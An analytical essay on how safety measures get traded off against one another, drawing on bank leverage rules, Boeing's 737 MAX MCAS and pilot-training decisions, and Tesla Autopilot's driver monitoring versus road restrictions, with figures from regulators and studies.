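*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) compares American banks that were approved for government capital during the 2008 crisis with similar banks that applied and were turned down. The approved banks' ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to the others, which made them look safer. But they became more willing to approve mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income, and they moved money from low-risk securities such as Treasury bonds into riskier ones. Most of the shift took place within categories that the capital ratios treat alike. The approved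 banks' estimated default risk rose by 21.4% relative to the banks that were turned down.

In Duchin and Sosyura's paper, banks that were approved for government capital but never received it took on about as much extra risk as banks that did receive it. This suggests that the new capital did not displace caution or make banks more dangerous. Approval may have led bankers to expect another rescue if they got into trouble, which would encourage risk-taking with or without new capital. The government may also have approved banks that were heading for more trouble anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by using banks' connections to politicians on the House of Representatives' finance committees, which affected approval, and got similar results.

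The study therefore provides little evidence on whether banks replace caution with capital, but it is quite useful for working out how to measure the result. The European estimate of a two-point rise in risk would be too low if banks also chose riskier assets within each category. Acosta Smith and colleagues assume in their model that banks measure and report risk accurately. They argue that misreporting would strengthen the case for a leverage rule, since extra capital also protects against risks that the weights miss. This holds for risks the bank was already taking, but if a leverage rule also leads banks to take more hidden risk, the net benefit is smaller than in the simulations.

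### When the extra capital is worth more

In the earlier AI race model, a weak filter made everyone less safe because the teams could give up all their caution. Banks cannot go that far, because the risk-weighted rule becomes stricter than the leverage rule once they take enough risk. The two rules are complements in this respect, since each limits the behaviour that the other encourages. If regulators replaced the risk-weighted rule with the leverage rule, the bank in the first table could put all £100 million into loans with the same £3 million of capital, and a 3% loss would wipe out its capital.

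The net gain also depends on how far the leverage rule raises a bank's capital. In Acosta Smith and colleagues' model, a requirement set just above what the bank already holds adds almost no protection, but the bank no longer has to hold more capital for riskier assets, so the expected loss to depositors or their insurer rises. The benefits are largest for banks that start with very little capital, and the estimates suggest that the benefits begin to shrink once capital reaches around 5% of assets.

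If shareholders insist on a very high return, a strict leverage rule can force a bank into riskier assets to meet that demand, and depositors' expected losses may rise. In the paper's illustrative example, this happens only if the required return is above 21%. The model holds the required return fixed, but shareholders might accept less from a bank that has become safer, which would weaken the incentive to take risk.

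### Competition or the rule itself

Neither the European nor the American leverage study tests the effect of competition. The banks in Acosta Smith and colleagues' model do not compete for customers but still shift to riskier assets because capital is expensive, as a bank with no rivals would.

The pressure to hold riskier assets comes from the return on capital. Suppose the bank in the first table earns 0.1% a year on bonds and 1% on loans after costs. Its profit is £190,000, or 24% of its original £0.8 million of capital. With £3 million of capital and the same assets, the return drops to about 6%, ignoring the interest saved on deposits. Holding £37.5 million of loans raises it to about 15%. Shareholders who can earn 10% elsewhere would object to 6% even if the country had no other banks.

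J.P. Morgan gave a similar reason in 2014. In a passage that Choi and colleagues quote, it warned that a leverage proposal would have encouraged banks to replace safe, low-yielding assets with riskier ones that had "a higher relative return of capital." This is good evidence of a motive, but the motive concerns shareholders' earnings, and the passage does not mention losing business to a rival.

Competition could still make the shift larger. A bank with few rivals can charge borrowers more to cover the cost of extra capital, but one with many rivals may have to take risks to earn that money. The covered American banks also competed with smaller banks that the rule exempted. Testing this would require comparing banks under the same rule in markets with more and less competition.

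The timing suggests that the rules determined whether banks moved towards riskier or safer assets. American banks' securities became riskier relative to those of the uncovered banks just after the final terms appeared, when there was no obvious reason for competition to have changed. In Europe, regulators announced tougher risk-weighted rules at the same time as the leverage rule. Banks that fell short of the risk-weighted rules tended to reduce their average risk weight, by 0.3 to 1.7 points, though this result is less robust. Some market pressure may even have encouraged safety, since the most constrained American banks began raising capital sharply in early 2015, when they first had to publish their leverage ratios.

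### The American easing of 2025

In November 2025 US regulators relaxed the leverage rule for the largest banks, partly because of the substitution described above. Previously, a globally important banking group needed capital of more than 5% of its total exposure (a 3% minimum plus a 2% buffer) to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and its insured banks needed 6% to count as well capitalised. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025), the new buffer is half of one of the surcharges that regulators calculate from a group's importance to the financial system, capped at 1% for subsidiary banks. A group with a 2% surcharge therefore needs 4% instead of 5%, and its banks need at most 4% instead of 6%.

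Regulators justified the change in the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) by saying that a leverage rule should be a backstop. If it regularly requires more capital than the risk-weighted rule, a bank can swap a safer asset for a riskier one without needing more capital. They also worried that the old rule discouraged banks from trading Treasury bonds, which are low-risk but take up a lot of room on a balance sheet. Market participants had suggested that this could disrupt the Treasury market in a crisis. Greg Baer, president of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, said the change would make markets more liquid and leave banks very well capitalised, according to FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*.

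Opponents wanted higher requirements. In a co-written letter to the regulators, *U.S. Regulators should raise -- not lower -- big bank capital requirements*, Berner (2025) objected that the proposal substantially weakened protections introduced after the 2008 crisis. These include rules on long-term debt, which can absorb losses when a bank fails. The Federal Reserve's board approved the final version by five votes to two. American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks* reports that the final rule lowers capital requirements by less than 2% for the largest groups but by 28% for some of their subsidiary banks.

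Both leverage studies support the regulators' claim that a binding leverage rule pushes banks towards riskier assets. But the European study found that the extra capital added more safety than the riskier assets removed, which is a reason to keep the rule strict. The American study looked at banks more like the ones in question and found no clear gain in safety from the stricter rule, so relaxing it may do little harm.

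Neither study measures effects outside the banks, which are also part of total harm. Choi and colleagues cite research finding that leverage limits led banks to do less repo business, which is short-term lending secured on bonds. If that makes the Treasury market more fragile, some of the harm from the old rule fell on other investors.

Much depends on what banks do with the freed capital. The change frees little for the groups as a whole, because the risk-weighted rules still apply, but it frees more in the subsidiaries that hold customers' deposits. If those subsidiaries use it to hold more Treasury bonds, their assets become safer on average, although long-term bonds lose value when interest rates rise. If they pass it to other parts of the group, depositors and the deposit insurer have less protection. The new standards took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt them from 1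 January. Because bank failures are rare, it will take years to judge the results by them. But the covered banks changed their securities holdings soon after the 2014 terms became final, so a move back towards safer assets could be visible much sooner.

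## Boeing 737 MAX: software and short courses instead of redesign and simulator training

The bank studies could not show whether fear of losing business to a rival contributed to riskier assets. The evidence of competitive pressure is much stronger for the Boeing 737 MAX, but it is harder to say which safety measures Boeing replaced. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software that Boeing had added to meet a handling rule forced the nose down because of false readings from one sensor.

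Much of the evidence comes from the US House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The company emails and presentations quoted in the report are more reliable evidence than the report's conclusions about them.

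### Airbus, American Airlines and a rebate

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. A month later, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees he didn't expect the company to put new engines on the 737. He preferred to build a new small aircraft by about the end of the decade.

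That spring, the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive, according to a New York Times account cited by the House Transportation Committee. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years but was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July it ordered 260 from Airbus, but also committed to 100 737s with new engines and 100 of the existing model. Boeing formally launched the 737 MAX in August.

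The threat of losing American Airlines explains Boeing's change of plan better than the saving does. One industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion, a saving that would also have appealed to a company with no rivals. But Boeing had known about the saving in January and still leaned towards a new aircraft.

Boeing was also under pressure to limit pilot training. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous model, the 737 Next Generation. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million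 on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken about 7% to 8% of the profit on each aircraft. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective for the programme.

### How software met the handling rule

The original 737 of the 1960s sat low so that passengers could board by stairs and ground crews could load luggage by hand. On the Next Generation model, the engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches.

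The new position changed how the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, losing lift, and the aircraft begins to fall. When the MAX's nose was already high, adding thrust tended to raise it further. Pilots also noticed that the control column's resistance slackened as they pulled it back during a turning manoeuvre that the FAA requires as a test, whereas the rules require a smooth response.

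Boeing's engineers first considered attaching small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. They then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the side of the fuselage measured a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The handling rule was a mandated control, and Boeing did not replace it. It was a *performance rule*, which sets out how an aircraft must behave and lets the manufacturer choose how to comply. Boeing met it with software, MCAS, instead of metal vanes or a new airframe. Software can meet such a rule safely, so the case against MCAS depends on how Boeing designed it.

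Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. This was tolerable only if someone could quickly correct the sensor's errors, and Boeing assumed that pilots would. Federal guidance allowed them four seconds to respond. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the danger of such a delay in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and the rules did not require it to.

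In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds, to meet the FAA's stall requirements. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis. The programme's chief engineer, who approved the change, later told the committee's staff that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### A two-hour course

The FAA grades the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft on a scale from level A up to level E. Level A training can consist of printed material. Boeing wanted level B, which requires no simulator, and planned for at most 16 hours of computer-based lessons. The FAA provisionally agreed to level B in August 2016 and estimated that the course would take about two hours.

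Boeing had worked for this result for years. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. On the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company asked the FAA to delete references to MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA agreed, unaware of the redesign. The House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

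Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It pointed out in a September 2020 letter to the committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the system by name to regulators and airlines and had called it new. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA knew about MCAS, but that Boeing had given the information in fragments to separate groups of officials, which made the system's importance hard to see.

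The FAA had not required simulator training for the MAX, so the course did not replace a mandated control. Boeing avoided a control that the FAA might have imposed if it had understood the aircraft better. The course did not protect against an MCAS failure, because Boeing had kept MCAS out of the training material. But it did displace simulator training at one airline, which had considered providing it voluntarily until Boeing's chief technical pilot dissuaded the airline.

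The training objective also kept other safety equipment off the aircraft. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a calculated speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training. Better instruments and better training are normally complements, but this link between them gave Boeing a reason to do without both.

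Boeing also obtained an exception from an FAA regulation on crew alerts. Most airliners designed since 1982 have a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing warned that complying would endanger the schedule and have a "significant impact" on pilot training, and proposed to argue that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety. The FAA accepted the argument. Here Boeing avoided a required safety measure without replacing it with a new one, since the MAX largely kept the older 737's warnings.

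### Two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor. The crew landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

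A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings after a normal take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing 157.

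On paper, a disaster required both a bad sensor and a crew that failed to correct it, but these failures were not independent. The false reading that activated MCAS also produced false warnings, so the pilots had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault amid confusing alerts. Before certification, Boeing had not tested in a simulator how pilots would cope with such a combination of failures.

An alert telling pilots that the two sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing had made this alert standard on the MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80% of the fleet did not have. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash.

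Simulator training would not necessarily have saved either aircraft. The off-duty pilot's success suggests that knowing the right response could be enough. But the training would have had to include a false MCAS activation, which instructors could hardly simulate when their manuals did not mention the system. Information alone also had limits, since the Ethiopian crash happened four months after Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November 2018. Even after the first crash, Boeing proposed that pilots should need only printed material about MCAS.

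In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A full count of the harm would subtract any deaths that MCAS prevented by averting stalls, but that number is probably small, since Boeing told the FAA that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. An MCAS that compared both sensors could have given much the same protection without the same risk.

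### Repairs to the aircraft and the incentives

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. To return it to service, Boeing planned to make MCAS use data from both sensors and stop it from activating repeatedly. In January 2020 Boeing also recommended simulator training for MAX pilots, giving up the objective of avoiding such training, which had shaped the programme. By late 2022 Boeing had fixed the flight-control system, according to AviationPros' *Congress Clears FAA to Certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 Unchanged*.

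Congress also tried to change the incentives. A December 2020 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, bars manufacturers from offering rebates tied to pilot training before the FAA has decided what training an aircraft needs, which rules out contracts like the one with Southwest. The law also requires the FAA to review manufacturers' training proposals independently. But airlines still save money when their pilots need less training, so manufacturers have a reason to keep it short.

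### The 2022 exchange

Under the same law, the FAA could not certify a new airliner model from 27 December 2022 unless the aircraft had a modern crew-alerting system that helped pilots prioritize warnings. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already certified, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10, for which Boeing had more than 1,000 orders, were going to miss the deadline.

Some aviation unions told Congress that keeping the deadline could threaten the new aircraft and lead to job losses, according to Claims Journal (2022). Boeing itself cited "commonality" across the MAX family, according to The American Prospect (2022). Opponents of changing the deadline included relatives of people killed in the crashes, the retired airline captain Chesley Sullenberger, and Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee.

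In December 2022 Congress exempted every model whose manufacturer had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, Boeing must equip all MAX aircraft, at its own expense, with two safety upgrades or FAA-approved equivalents. One adds a calculated measure of the angle of attack. The other lets pilots silence stall and overspeed alerts, and AIN's *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden* (2022) describes it as a switch for use when a stall warning is false.

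| Aircraft | Required by the 2020 law | Required after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| MAX 7 and MAX 10 | Modern alerting system | Two upgrades |
| MAX 8 and MAX 9 | No change to alerts | Two upgrades |

This is the clearest substitution of all the changes to the MAX. Congress accepted an alternative measure in place of a control required by law, and it put the waiver and the alternative in the same section of the statute. An earlier proposal would have lifted the deadline without conditions, so Congress could easily have dropped the control without replacing it.

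The exchange gave up a modern alerting system on two models in return for narrower safety upgrades on all of them. The upgrades address the failure that caused both crashes, whereas the alerting system would also help with faults nobody has foreseen. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 clearly gain, because the original deadline did not affect them. The gain for the MAX 10 is smaller than it looks, because Boeing was already flight-testing both upgrades on it, according to AviationPros.

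The effect on safety is still unknown, partly because the requirements take effect slowly. Every MAX built more than one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10 must have the upgrades, and three years after certification, airlines may not fly any MAX without them. Boeing did not expect certification before late 2023, which would put the deadline for the whole fleet in late 2026 at the earliest. Even after that deadline, crashes are too rare to reveal the effect quickly. Simulator trials in which crews face the same faults under each alerting system would be a faster test.

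### Competition or poor engineering

Weak oversight and poor engineering may well have mattered more than competition. The MAX already had two sensors, so Boeing could have had MCAS compare them without adding another. Competition from the A320neo also did not require Boeing to skip a new failure analysis when it made MCAS more powerful. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found that Boeing had broken no rules, which suggests that the rules were inadequate. After battery incidents grounded Boeing's 787 in 2013, investigators found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight there too.

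But commercial pressure also affected oversight. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who are supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded reported "undue pressure". One of these employees agreed to the plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. With more independent inspectors, the same competition with Airbus might only have made the aircraft later or more expensive.

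Boeing's losses suggest that it misjudged the risk. By January 2020 the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion, about 50 times the largest discount it could have owed Southwest. A company that understood the danger would have paid for simulator training. Competition explains well why Boeing wanted to avoid that training, but it doesn't explain why Boeing believed it was safe to do so.

The documents show that commercial aims influenced particular safety decisions, most clearly the rejection of synthetic airspeed, but not how often competition has this effect or whether Boeing would have designed MCAS better without a rival. The second crash adds little evidence on either question because it had the same cause as the first. A fairer test would compare many re-engined aircraft from manufacturers under different levels of competitive pressure. Airbus also put new engines on an existing aircraft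 while competing for the same customers, so the rush to re-engine does not by itself explain why MCAS depended on one sensor.

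## Tesla Autopilot: driver monitoring instead of limits on where it works

Boeing relied on pilots to correct faulty software within seconds. Tesla similarly relies on drivers, but they must supervise its Autopilot system for hours at a time. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must watch the road and take over whenever the system misses a hazard. Engineers call this Level 2, or partial, automation.

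A driver who has nothing to do for long periods tends to stop paying attention, especially if the driver-assistance system has worked well so far. A carmaker can guard against this with a deployment restriction, letting the system run only on suitable roads, such as motorways without junctions, where little crosses the car's path. It can also use a technical mitigation, checking whether drivers are paying attention and warning them if they aren't. Tesla relied mainly on warnings, while General Motors and Ford used both measures for their hands-free systems.

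### The 2017 recommendation

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to KQED, his hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes that Autopilot was in use. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in September 2017. According to Fortune (2017), its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Tesla had let the driver use the system outside the environment it was designed for and had given him "far too much leeway" to look away.

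The NTSB asked carmakers to limit each system to the conditions it was designed for, and to find a better way to check drivers' attention than sensing hands on the wheel. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, so it also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety and can demand recalls, to develop a way of verifying that carmakers had set such limits. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans" to do so, according to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021). These limits therefore never became mandatory.

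Tesla said it would evaluate the recommendations as its technology evolved. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in October 2021 that the company still had not responded to them. Tesla said it opposed road limits because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system.

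After the Williston crash, Tesla shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before an alert and based the timing partly on the type of road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. Tesla thus used information about the road to set how soon the car warned the driver, but not to determine whether Autopilot should be on. The NTSB said in 2021 that Level 2 cars could already identify the road they were on and determine whether it was suitable.

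In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Florida in similar circumstances. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a divided highway in Delray Beach with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. A lorry pulled out of one of them without coming to a full stop. The Tesla was travelling at 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The driver had switched on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no pressure on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds.

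A road limit would have kept Autosteer off, whereas a warning system had less than eight seconds to detect the problem and get the driver to react. He might still have crashed without Autosteer, since people also speed and look away in ordinary cars. Tesla wrote in its manual that Autosteer was "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", which arguably covers the road where he died. Elsewhere Tesla said more precisely that the feature was for controlled-access highways with no cross traffic. Neither statement bound the company, because both left it to drivers to respect the limit.

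### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case in January 2017 without a recall. It opened a second investigation after Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By the end of August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes. It kept 467 and set aside the rest because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, the data were too poor or the crash was unrelated, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024).

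In 211 of these crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) analysed 109 of the 211 and found that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those. In a related analysis of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though the drivers had satisfied Autopilot's attention checks.

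In another 111 crashes, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control stayed on, and the car drifted off the road. The last 145 happened on wet or slippery surfaces, where Tesla advised against using the system. A limit based on road type alone would not have prevented these, or collisions with fire engines parked on motorways, but one that also covered weather might have prevented some of them.

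NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for pairing weak attention checks with a permissive system. When a driver nudged the steering wheel, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. This gave Tesla drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone, which made inattention more likely.

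NHTSA took these findings to Tesla in October 2023, and on 12 December Tesla recalled every car equipped with Autopilot, about 2.03 million of them. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realise Autosteer has switched off | Optional setting that turns off cruise control at the same time |
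| Drivers can use Autopilot off motorways | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | More monitoring just after activation |
| Drivers stop paying attention later in the journey | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen in two models |

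The second row is the best evidence that Tesla used driver monitoring in place of a limit on where Autopilot works. The problem was where people used Autopilot, and investigators had recommended a restriction, but Tesla responded by monitoring drivers more closely in those places. US law requires a carmaker to remedy a safety defect, but Tesla could propose the form of the remedy, much as Boeing could choose how to meet the handling rule. This is not substitution in the strict sense, because Tesla did not relax an existing road limit.

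The one-week suspension, by contrast, restricts who may use the product. It complements monitoring, because the car has to detect inattention before it can suspend anybody, and drivers have more reason to heed a warning if ignoring it could mean losing the feature.

### Whether the recall worked

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened an inquiry into the recall (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It had already found 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the new software.

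| Crash type | Early 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Cars with the remedy, to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of car hits something in its path | 143 | 68 | 9 |
| Loss of grip | 53 | 92 | 6 |
| Autosteer switched off by accident | 55 | 56 | 5 |
| Total | 251 | 216 | 20 |
| Approximate number per month | 4.5 | 17 | 4.5 |

Crashes fell by about three-quarters compared with the year to August 2023, but did not fall compared with the earlier period. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the remedy's effect, because the number of Teslas on the road and NHTSA's sources both changed. For the middle column, NHTSA relied mainly on crash reports that it requires carmakers to file, and it had less video and vehicle data to check them against.

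The number of miles people drove on Autopilot with and without the new software is missing. Suppose the old rate of 17 crashes a month had continued, and cars with the update drove only a quarter of Autopilot miles between December and April. Those cars would have had about four crashes a month even if the update did nothing. If they drove nearly all the miles, the same count would suggest a large improvement. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage in both categories and for the number of warnings and suspensions.

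Its own tests cast doubt on the update, because testers who covered the cabin camera could not find any difference in when the warnings began before and after it. The setting meant to prevent confusion about Autosteer was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla also changed the new checks that follow activation and, outside the recall, released updates for slippery roads and high-speed turning lanes. Those updates may have helped, but they make it harder to isolate the recall's effect.

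Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy". The covered-camera test only partly supports this, because it does not show how well the warnings work when the camera has a clear view. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early October 2026, almost two and a half years after it opened the inquiry.

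A separate NHTSA investigation covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable software, which also requires an attentive driver. In March 2026 NHTSA moved that investigation to a more serious stage that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, according to the Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). The agency was examining nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog, glare or other poor visibility. Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of them. Here too, the danger came from conditions the system could not handle, and Tesla responded by improving the system.

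### Tesla's figures and the insurers' research

For the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot on and one for every 1.29 million miles driven in Teslas without it. These figures make Autopilot look more than five times as safe, but they don't separate motorways from other roads.

That omission could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose Autopilot has no effect on safety, and Teslas crash once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 90% of miles with Autopilot are on motorways but only 30% of miles without it are, there would be one crash per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.3 million without it, making Autopilot seem 2.4 times as safe. Drivers may also switch Autopilot off in bad weather or heavy traffic, which would widen the gap.

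NHTSA also objected that Tesla's published rates usually count only crashes in which an airbag or similar device fired. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. Tesla also does not learn of every serious crash, because a collision can damage the car's antenna or happen where there is no mobile signal. Comparing Tesla's count with all police-reported crashes would therefore make Tesla's crash rate look too low.

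But the gaps in the data can also make Tesla look worse than its rivals. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned learn about crashes mainly when customers file claims, so they probably miss more of them. For this reason, NHTSA's investigators looked at how individual crashes had happened rather than basing their findings on a simple comparison of crash reports.

Insurers have less reason to favour a particular system. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, and its sister organisation studied insurance claims and police reports for Nissan and BMW cars and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking, which many of the same cars have, has a much better record. The result may not apply to Autopilot, but it weakens the argument that limiting the roads where Autopilot works would cause deaths by keeping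 a protective technology switched off.

The institute also studied how 14 drivers adapted to attention warnings while each used a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. They learned to respond to the first reminder before it escalated, and many kept doing other things between reminders. This resembles offsetting behaviour, although the drivers were adapting to the check rather than to greater safety. It also means that a fall in serious warnings after an update is weak evidence that drivers are paying more attention.

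### Road limits and cameras together

General Motors introduced its hands-free system, Super Cruise, in 2017. It works only on roads the company has mapped, and a camera checks whether the driver is looking ahead. Ford's BlueCruise uses both measures too. It operates on 97% of the US and Canadian highways that have no junctions or traffic signals, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

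Hands-free driving makes driver monitoring and limits on where the system works complements. A steering-wheel sensor can't monitor drivers who are allowed to let go, so the carmaker needs a camera. Drivers with their hands off the wheel may also react more slowly, which makes it more important to keep the car away from crossings. Attention checks are especially useful on long motorway journeys because they are monotonous.

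An example with invented figures shows how the two protections differ. Suppose the car misses one hazard in every 10,000 miles on motorways and ten in the same distance on other roads, and the driver fails to catch 1% of those misses. The car would then crash once per million miles on motorways and once per 100,000 miles elsewhere. A camera that halves the driver's lapses would halve both rates. If the driver would crash once per 500,000 miles on the other roads without automation, using automation there would still be 2.5 times as dangerous, even with the camera. Restricting automation to motorways would remove that extra danger but would not reduce motorway crashes, half of which the camera would prevent.

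The effect of a road limit depends on how safely people drive by hand, because they will still make those journeys. If they crashed more often than once per 200,000 miles without automation, the limit would increase total harm. Nobody has published the mileage and crash data needed to make this comparison for Autopilot.

Two crashes described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) show that combining driver monitoring with limits on where a system works does not guarantee safety. In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the stopped car's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stationary car at about 72 mph and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. In each case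 the vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

Both Fords were on roads where the company allowed hands-free driving. The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked away, probably at the car's navigation screen, and glanced only briefly at the road. Each glance reset the warning timer, so he could look away most of the time without triggering the warning. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Ford's camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

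Ford's limit on where the system worked also didn't exclude roadworks. The Philadelphia crash happened in roadworks, where hands-free mode allowed the driver to go 27 mph over the 45 mph limit. The NTSB found that at 45 mph, Ford's collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert her sooner or soften the impact. It criticised Ford for permitting hands-free driving in roadworks and for letting drivers switch off automatic braking. It recommended that Ford require automatic braking whenever BlueCruise is on, limit excessive speed and redesign the camera's checks to detect many short distractions.

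NHTSA had upgraded its own investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025. The two crashes show that a driver-monitoring camera can be as easy to satisfy as a steering-wheel sensor, but they are too few to show whether Ford's system is safer than Tesla's. Ford's cars also do not report airbag deployments to the company, so Ford may miss crashes that Tesla would detect.

### Market pressure or Tesla's preference

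The evidence of competitive pressure is much weaker here than in Boeing's case. No document like the Southwest contract has emerged to show that Tesla expected to lose a specific sale by limiting Autopilot to certain roads. Tesla's stated reason for not limiting it was that drivers should decide where to use the system, and a company with no rivals could have given the same reason. General Motors and Ford sold cars with such limits in the same market, so competition did not force every carmaker to do without them.

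However, those two companies let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads, which may have made up for the limits. Tesla's drivers had to keep hold of the wheel but could use Autopilot on many more roads. If buyers valued that wider use, a road limit would have removed one of Tesla's main advantages. The limit would have cost little to engineer, since the cars could already identify the road. Lost appeal to customers therefore more likely deterred Tesla than expense did, though this is an inference about its motive.

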